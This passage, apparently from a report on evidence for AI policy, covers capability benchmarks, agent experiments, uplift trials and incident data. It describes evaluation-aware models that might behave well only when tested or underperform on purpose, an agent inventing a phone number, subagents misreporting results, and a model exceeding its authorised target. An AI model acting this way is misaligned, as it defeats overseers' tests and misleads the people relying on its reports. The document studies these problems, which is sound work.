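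On each topic, between 54 and 68 per cent of people moved towards the evidence, and between 11 and 25 per cent moved away from it. In the larger study, conservatives moved 12.8 points on average and liberals moved 14.7. Political extremists moved less than moderates, but this difference was also very small.

These results make it hard to argue that people simply ignore political evidence. But the averages include people who read evidence for their own side, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Participants also saw evidence on only one side of each question and had no allies to disappoint. Policy-oriented learning requires lasting changes in belief, and the researchers didn't check whether the new beliefs lasted.

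The researchers are themselves opponents who accept the same data. They agreed on the size and direction of the effects, but recognised that some scholars would read them as support for the theory that conservatives are more rigid, and others as support for the theory that the two sides are alike. They had chosen not to decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter.

### What made the data acceptable

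The Six Cities reanalysis had joint funding, access to the raw data and a plan that outsiders could criticise in advance. Each answered a different objection, but the case can't show which mattered most because all three were present at once.

Joint funding made it harder to claim that one side had bought the result, but it included only part of the opposition. Power and steel companies also fought the limits, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*, and they were not among the institute's usual funders. An AI testing body funded half by government and half by the largest developers could have the same problem with smaller developers, and the present-harms camp might distrust both funders.

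Access to the raw data let independent researchers check the original calculations. Giving the data to an intermediary protected participants' privacy, but this satisfied only people who trusted the intermediary, and by 2013 some powerful politicians wanted the data themselves. Records of people's conversations with AI systems raise a similar privacy problem. Detailed results on dangerous capabilities are even harder to share, because publishing them could help someone misuse a model.

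Discussing the methods in advance let critics raise their objections before they knew the results, but it didn't commit anyone to a conclusion. Without that commitment, both sides can claim that the same result supports them, as happened in a dispute that Sarewitz describes. Oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by sending sound through the ocean, and biologists feared that this would harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists thought it proved them right. To avoid these opposite readings, the two sides would have had to agree beforehand on how much risk to the whales was acceptable, which was a large part of what they disagreed about.

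The reanalysis also took three years. That delay was tolerable for a study of air pollution, because people were still breathing fine particles when the results came out, but developers would probably have replaced an AI model long before then. Rival camps would do better to agree on access and methods before a model exists, and to reuse that agreement for each new model.

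## Capability evaluations: agreed scores and disputed meaning

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Its designers can settle the methods before a model exists and then apply them to each new model. People with opposed views of AI often accept the resulting scores, but they disagree much more about what a high score implies for real work or for danger.

### How behaviour becomes a score

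Evaluators start by choosing tasks. Most use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks that a program can grade. SWE-bench, for example, gives models real bugs from software projects and runs tests on their fixes.

Evaluators also have to connect a language model to other software, known as a harness or scaffold, because the model on its own only produces text. The harness lets the model use tools and determines what information the model keeps from one step to the next. Evaluators usually also limit how long the model can run or how much the run can cost.

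The number of attempts can matter a lot. Suppose a model solves a task half the time. In five attempts, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>), but only a 3 per cent chance of succeeding every time (0.5<sup>5</sup>). Someone worried about criminals would look at the first figure, because a criminal can keep trying, while a hospital would care more about the second.

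The choice of grader can change the result too. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long tasks, to be graded by human experts. But people commonly report scores from a version graded by a language model, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

### One model, two scores

In March 2026 the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions at each step. The agent has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that models can't memorise them.

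The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. An agent scores 100 per cent only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the early models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, and ARC Prize traced their failures to three recurring reasoning errors after examining 160 runs. Scores rose sharply within months. The table combines figures from Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the last three models, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

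| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. OpenAI had argued for both features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the standard setup.

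Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored on the standard setup at its highest reasoning level. The 99.9 per cent score cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 spent on the 62.7 per cent score.

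Both scores are legitimate. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted one is better for finding out what a model can do when its users equip it well. Assessments of dangerous abilities should consider the adapted score, because a competent attacker would not choose the worse setup.

Constantin describes a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The comparison is misleading because the scores came from different setups. On the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. That is still a huge improvement in two months, so the corrected comparison doesn't support the view that little had changed.

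Repeated attempts can also raise a score. Zeng and colleagues reported 99 per cent on the public games using their own harness. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then used the newer Fable 5 to rerun any game on which Opus scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They disclosed this procedure and said that ARC Prize had not verified the result. But a reader who saw only the 99 per cent figure might reasonably assume that one model had achieved it in a single attempt.

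### What a perfect score predicts

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. ARC Prize wants its tests to measure the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A model could play these games perfectly and still lack that ability.

When OpenAI launched the model, it advertised the 99.9 per cent score in *GPT-6 Astra*. Neither ARC Prize nor the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, disputed the score. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the result "great and impressive" but denied that it proved AGI, and he expected many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world.

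OpenAI's definition of AGI includes a standard based on economic work. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores do not show whether Astra meets that standard, and OpenAI published no GDPval result for the model, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were already pointing out faults in GPT-6.2 Astra when it reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

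There is some reason to think that the games measure something important. By December AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and solve a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's team attributed both results to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration. But a computer can check a proof, and Marcus had predicted that Astra would do best in fields where answers are verifiable. A sceptic can therefore accept the proofs and still doubt that the model could run a company or a laboratory. ARC Prize is designing its next test around inventing new ideas, which it regards as the remaining gap.

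Kapoor and colleagues think the problem is common to benchmarks. Much of the public debate relies on benchmarks, including METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. If a task is precise enough for a program to grade, developers can train a model to do well on it. Kapoor and colleagues cite work showing that software maintainers would reject many fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. A model can also improve its score on multiple-choice medical questions by always guessing, a habit that would harm patients.

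Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. An agent may fail because it is blocked by a CAPTCHA or reaches a limit on requests. People who expect superintelligence soon and people who think AI is a normal technology have jointly acknowledged that benchmarks are becoming too easy for models. But they can draw different conclusions from a flawed benchmark, because it may overstate or understate what models can do.

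One way to check construct validity is to see whether different tests of the same ability agree. Researchers at Epoch, an AI research organisation, had several models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, play a complicated board game 30 times and keep notes on what they learned. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* that the models did not improve, which is consistent with the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of the time. Running the same experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra would help to show whether its perfect score reflects a general ability to learn from experience.

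### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to find out what agents can do outside benchmarks. Its first paper has 18 authors, who come from universities, companies, non-profit organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They include Rishi Bommasani, who led the call for evidence-based AI policy, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

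CRUX researchers give an agent one long task in a realistic setting and study the full record of its actions. They can help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, which would be impractical across hundreds of benchmark tasks. They want to know the best an agent can do, because something that is expensive and unreliable today may soon be common. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one or two runs are too few to rank models or show how reliable an agent is.

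In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The experiment tested programming less than the other steps in publishing an app, such as certificates, forms and Apple's review. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

The run cost about $991, but building and submitting the app cost $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to save money, it reorganised the checks and cut their cost from $35 an hour to $3.

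The researchers stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The other was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details they had given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one, and nobody noticed at the time. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing.

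A single success is good evidence here, because the question was whether an agent could do this at all. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published, since a spammer could use the same method to submit apps in bulk. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly and someone who expects a catastrophe could both accept that warning without agreeing about superintelligence.

### Agents attempt AI research

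The team's second experiment, published in July 2026, is closer to the centre of the dispute. Many forecasts of explosive progress, including *AI 2027*, depend on AI R&D automation, which means using AI to do the research and engineering that produce better AI. Agents had already beaten experts on some research tasks where the goal was to improve a single number. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle a question with no such number.

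The evaluation took its questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, so that the AI agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

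Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credits. It could delegate work to other agents and get reviews from several AI tools.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 ("Reject") and the one on tables scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas sensible. The researchers looked for fabricated or misrepresented experiments in the final papers and found none. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the errors each time.

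Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons for the failures:

- **Poor judgement.** The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and didn't recognise how far their work fell short of a good paper.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** An AI reviewer never once recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats and made narrower claims.
- **Failure to start again.** The agent working on tables abandoned six approaches in its first 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist.
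- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left about 60 per cent of their model budget unspent.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents ignored rules about how long to explore. One planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five.

The most obvious objection is that the setup caused the failures. This is hard to dismiss because GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 37 points when the setup preserved its reasoning. In the July experiment, a software bug forced the researchers' system to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost accumulated context. Kirgis and colleagues reply that both runs failed in similar ways despite this difference. They also repeated the task on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. Sol found better data but otherwise made many of the same mistakes,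 and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

That answer is reasonable for July's models but less informative about later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Even in July, the team couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Six days was also much less time than the original authors had spent, although the agents didn't use all their resources.

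The grading is another weakness, because the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents also had to submit something, which may have led them to write up negative results when a human researcher would have kept looking.

The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. Their funding came partly from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the network around the risk-focused camp, and OpenAI supplied credits for testing its model. This mix of views and backers makes it harder to argue that one camp paid for the result it wanted, but the core team still had discretion over what to test.

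### Can a reading of logs count as data?

CRUX relies mainly on experts reading and judging, so on a strict interpretation it doesn't supply the quantitative data that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's hypothesis requires. But the team publishes logs and reviews, so opponents can still check much of the work. Anyone who doubts that the first agent invented a phone number can look it up, and outsiders can count the money, hours and interventions themselves.

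These data are as subjective as the hypothesis predicts, because recounting can't settle whether an agent lacked creativity. The CRUX collaborators disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on their first idea. The diagnosis matters because better software might stop an agent from forgetting its deadline, while a lack of creativity could be a more lasting limit.

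Converting such judgements into numbers wouldn't necessarily make them more reliable. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the one that was accepted.

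The small sample is a bigger problem for the second experiment than for the first. One published app is enough to show that an agent can publish an app, but a few rejected papers don't show that agents can't do research. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.4<sup>3</sup>). The logs help, because they show that these runs were far from success, but two research questions are still weak evidence for a claim about AI research in general.

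### Models that suspect a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it creates a further difficulty, but a manageable one for most capability evaluations. If an agent gets an app into the App Store, it has the ability, whether or not it knew about the test. Kapoor and colleagues therefore told their agent they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help. They suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number instead of asking. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a model could in principle do badly on purpose.

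The problem is much worse for alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave. If a model that can't distinguish tests from real use misbehaved in 40 per cent of situations of some kind, its chance of passing ten tests in a row would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. Ten passes would therefore be strong evidence that such a model doesn't misbehave that often.

If the bad model recognises 96 per cent of tests, always behaves well in those, and has a 60 per cent chance of passing each of the others, its chance of passing any one test is 0.96 + (0.04 × 0.6), or 0.984. Its chance of passing all ten is about 85 per cent. Evaluators would learn very little from ten clean results, since the bad model would usually produce them too. Running more tests of the same kind would be a slow way to catch it.

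In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a figure of this size in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model can consider this possibility without being sure of it, and even being sure would not show that it changed its behaviour. The calculation therefore describes a bad case and is not a finding about Mythos.

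Still, such suspicion gives opponents a reason to read a good result differently. OpenAI reported that in one test GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Suspicious readers would ask whether the newer model is safer, as trusting readers would conclude, or has only become better at spotting the test. The score alone isn't enough to tell.

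### Who uses the scores

The best sign that people on several sides accept ARC-AGI-3 is that they have used it in their own arguments. In July The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's score of 7.8 per cent "scandalous" while praising its work elsewhere. In September OpenAI used the same benchmark to advertise Astra. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and took Astra's use of them as vindication. But much of this is people finding new support for what they already thought.

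CRUX has a different claim to acceptance, because its collaborators hold a range of views and the core team published its own. But shared authorship is weaker evidence of acceptance than use by opponents. It would be a better sign if people who expect AI to automate research soon cited the July failures in their forecasts.

The camps share no theory of what either kind of result implies about the speed of AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues concede that AI might greatly accelerate research without being able to do open-ended projects alone, if most progress comes from improving measurable targets. In that case, the agents' engineering skill would matter more than their rejected papers. Someone who thinks research depends on judgement would conclude from the same two runs that the rejected papers matter more.

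The scores bear most directly on secondary beliefs about what particular models can do. The July experiment also bears on a premise behind the fear of runaway AI, but it would take several more inferences to get from its result to the policy core belief about how serious the danger is.

CRUX has started to record people's predictions before they see the results. Before the July experiment, twelve collaborators gave the agents a median 30 per cent chance of earning at least a "Weak Accept". Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to run into errors they couldn't resolve. The team has invited people who disagree with it to help design later studies. Before the next study, members of rival camps could state which grade would change their forecasts of AI R&D automation, and by how many years.

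## Uplift studies: what controlled trials can and cannot settle

The CRUX agents worked mostly alone, but many of the disputed benefits and dangers of AI depend on what people do with it. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. The most convincing are randomised controlled trials, which can separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. These trials are closer than most evidence about AI to the accepted quantitative data described in Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's hypothesis.

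### A trial with an agreed outcome

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each one, and helped them find cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the main results.

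If women had chosen their own method, those who chose AI might have been younger or healthier. Randomly assigning so many people makes the groups nearly identical on average, so any difference in the results should come from the AI or from chance. A confidence interval shows how much of the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be the rate of interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They also decided that AI could be up to 20 per cent worse and still count as acceptable. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, but it made an increase of 20 per cent or more unlikely.

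Screening with AI also detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and the two groups had the same rate of correct all-clears.

A radiologist who distrusted AI and a company that sold it could both have accepted these terms before the trial began. They would agree on what a missed cancer is, and the margin expressed a value judgement about acceptable risk as a number, set before anyone saw the data. The oceanographers and biologists who argued about whales never set such a number. Interval cancers are still a proxy, since patients care more about surviving than about when doctors find a tumour, but doctors understand fairly well how the two are connected. The Swedish government, regional cancer centres and a cancer charity funded the trial.

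### Developers who felt faster

Trials of AI in software development are less consistent in the outcomes they measure. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant finished a set programming task 55.8 per cent faster. It also describes a trial of 4,867 developers at several companies, which found an average productivity gain of 26 per cent, mostly among junior staff. Some workplace studies count lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both even when no more work gets done. For example, it may write wordier code, or developers may split one change into three.

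Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring time. Their team at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then decided at random whether AI could be used for each one. Most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

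Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger reductions, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including how well the developers already knew their projects and how large those projects were. They warned that AI might well speed up people working on small or unfamiliar projects, and that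 later models might speed up these developers too.

Fortune presented the result as a challenge to "the dominant narrative" that AI makes workplaces more efficient, an interpretation that suits the normal-technology camp. People who worry about runaway AI have also used the trial. A commenter on one of their forums cited it as a reason to doubt Anthropic researchers' high estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work. This is a good sign that both sides accept the trial, although their common ground is mostly a distrust of self-reports.

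### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Cotra noted that the trial ran into trouble because people no longer wanted to give up AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after being used to taking an Uber. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

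In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of its size.

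*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) objected to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18 per cent productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, made the opposite mistake by describing the original developers' result as "essentially unchanged". It may have misread METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", in which the minus sign means that tasks took less time.

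The developers' refusal to work without AI was ambiguous too. METR took it mainly as a sign that they expected AI to help them a lot. The Next Web asked whether the gains were "real or perceived", since developers might depend on a tool that creates more bugs than it prevents. The first trial had shown that developers can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster, so their refusal can't settle whether the gains are real.

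Researchers have since looked for designs that don't require anyone to give up AI. A May survey by METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work, but it still relied on self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

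This design solves the recruitment problem by comparing one model with another on a particular task, so it can show which helps more but not how much either helps compared with no AI. It also provides little evidence about research inside AI companies as a whole, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined with access to internal data.

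### Novices in a biology laboratory

The first uplift studies of biological misuse mostly tested written work rather than laboratory work. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks, with and without GPT-4. AI raised average scores by less than one point out of ten, and the gains were not statistically significant. A study for the research organisation RAND that year found little difference between plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone. Some participants had trouble because the models refused to answer, so the result partly reflects the models' safeguards.

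Neither study could show whether AI helps people do hands-on work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) described a small pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a basic exercise. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, then ran a much larger trial.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that represent some of the skills needed to build a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without some of their usual safeguards. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people assessing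 the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could have been from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Participants with AI did get further through most of the tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Unlike METR's developers, the participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping.

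Participants in almost all uplift studies know whether they have AI, which could affect how hard they try. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that AI helped people reproduce published research, but the problem is worse there because its five participants were also its co-authors.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month as the laboratory trial, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, and outperformed experts on some tests. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary, pointed out that accuracy had risen only from 5 per cent to 17 per cent. The study and the laboratory trial give very different impressions but don't contradict each other, because AI can help someone answer questions about biology without giving them the practical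 skill to do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer.

### How many people a trial needs

Active Site's trial was the largest of its kind, but it was too small to detect anything except a very large effect.

Suppose 5 per cent of novices can finish a project without AI, and researchers want to know whether AI raises this to 10 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase if it is real. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

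*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The two error rates determine the values 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8. The part in square brackets reflects how much results vary from person to person. Here it is (0.05 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.90), or 0.1375. Dividing that by the square of the difference, 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying by 2.8<sup>2</sup>, or 7.84, gives about 431.

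The researchers would therefore need about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as Active Site had. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a difference that by the same formula requires only about 66 people per group. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

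Money might not be the main obstacle to a larger trial. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the study, put its cost at $1.9 million in a post for METR (2026), or about $12,400 per participant. A trial with 860 people would therefore cost less than $11 million even if costs grew in proportion to its size, and Righetti says most are fixed. Finding staff who can run such a trial is harder, and this one took four people more than a year.

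### Reassuring or inconclusive

Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work, and that the average benefit on a typical task was probably modest. Righetti took the trial as evidence that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. People who had seen AI models outscore virologists on written tests had some reason to feel reassured.

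Others stressed what the trial had left open. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reported no significant advantage on the main outcome but a positive trend across the individual steps. Some people in effective altruism argued that novices were the wrong group to study, because AI would make experts dangerous first. Both responses are compatible with the data. The trial is good evidence against the fivefold increase that some people might have feared, but weak evidence against a doubling, which could matter if many people tried.

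Even a trial of 860 novices would leave out the people who matter most. Trials measure average effects well, but the danger may come from rare people who are nothing like the average. If one person in a thousand had the skill and persistence to cause a disaster with AI's help, a group of 77 would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including one. In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates, and they scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of their plans was fully workable. There appears to be no public trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory.

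Researchers also can't ethically measure the outcome in dispute, whereas the Swedish team could wait to see who developed cancer. They have to use a harmless proxy and then argue about how it relates to an attack. Active Site's tasks were easier than a real attacker's because it supplied the materials and equipment and simplified some of the work. But an attacker could have helpers and more than eight weeks. Succeeding at a laboratory task is also not the same as harming someone, and most people who could cause harm never try.

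The results also go out of date. Righetti counted four new leading models released during the trial, and the paper appeared about six months after the trial ended. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running a large trial every six months to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on each model. This could work if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial reveals a problem, but not for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't take it back.

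### Forecasters who changed their estimates

Unlike most evidence about AI, the laboratory trial has a record of what people believed before and after they saw its results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Their median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

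The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the forecasts moved noticeably closer together.

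This is some of the best evidence so far that data can narrow a disagreement about AI risk. Few people changed their minds in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which offered little new data. But Parry and colleagues also showed their forecasters one another's estimates, which can make estimates converge without any new data. The survey recorded the forecasters' professions but not which camp they belonged to. Many may have had no public position to defend, which would make them more like Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's policy brokers than committed opponents.

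The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Hong and colleagues consulted both on the design but gave neither authority over it. The disagreements that followed were about what the result meant for other people and later models, not about how many participants had finished. In software, by contrast, the second METR trial lost much of its value because its comparison group was disappearing.

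The biology trial mainly provides evidence about a secondary belief, whether mid-2025 models could turn novices into capable laboratory workers, and less directly about forecasts of outbreaks. It provides almost no evidence about whether people will keep control of more advanced AI, because it studied people using AI as a tool. The developer trials provide evidence about a different secondary belief, how much AI speeds up skilled work, and about the forecasts of AI R&D automation that depend on it. The camps have not agreed on how to infer the speed of AI progress from hours saved on a programming task.

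The forecasters did spell out such a link for biology. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 5 per cent without AI and 25 per cent with it. Their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The link is a judgement, but the forecasters committed to it before seeing any such result. Most of them expected a much smaller effect in 2026, with a median success rate of 7 per cent for people with AI. A repeat would show whether they were right and, if they weren't, whether they changed their estimates as they said they would.

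## Incident data: counts, rates and missing reports

Incident data come from ordinary use of AI rather than from trials, so they can include harms that nobody thought to test for. A typical record gives the date, the AI system, the organisations that built and used it, what happened, who was harmed, and a source, usually a news report.

To turn a count of such records into a rate, researchers need a definition of the event and a denominator, such as miles driven or conversations held. To judge whether the rate is high, they also need something to compare it with. They have all three for driverless taxis, but for general-purpose AI they mostly lack the denominator and the comparison.

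### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At the human rate, its taxis would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, rather than about 180.

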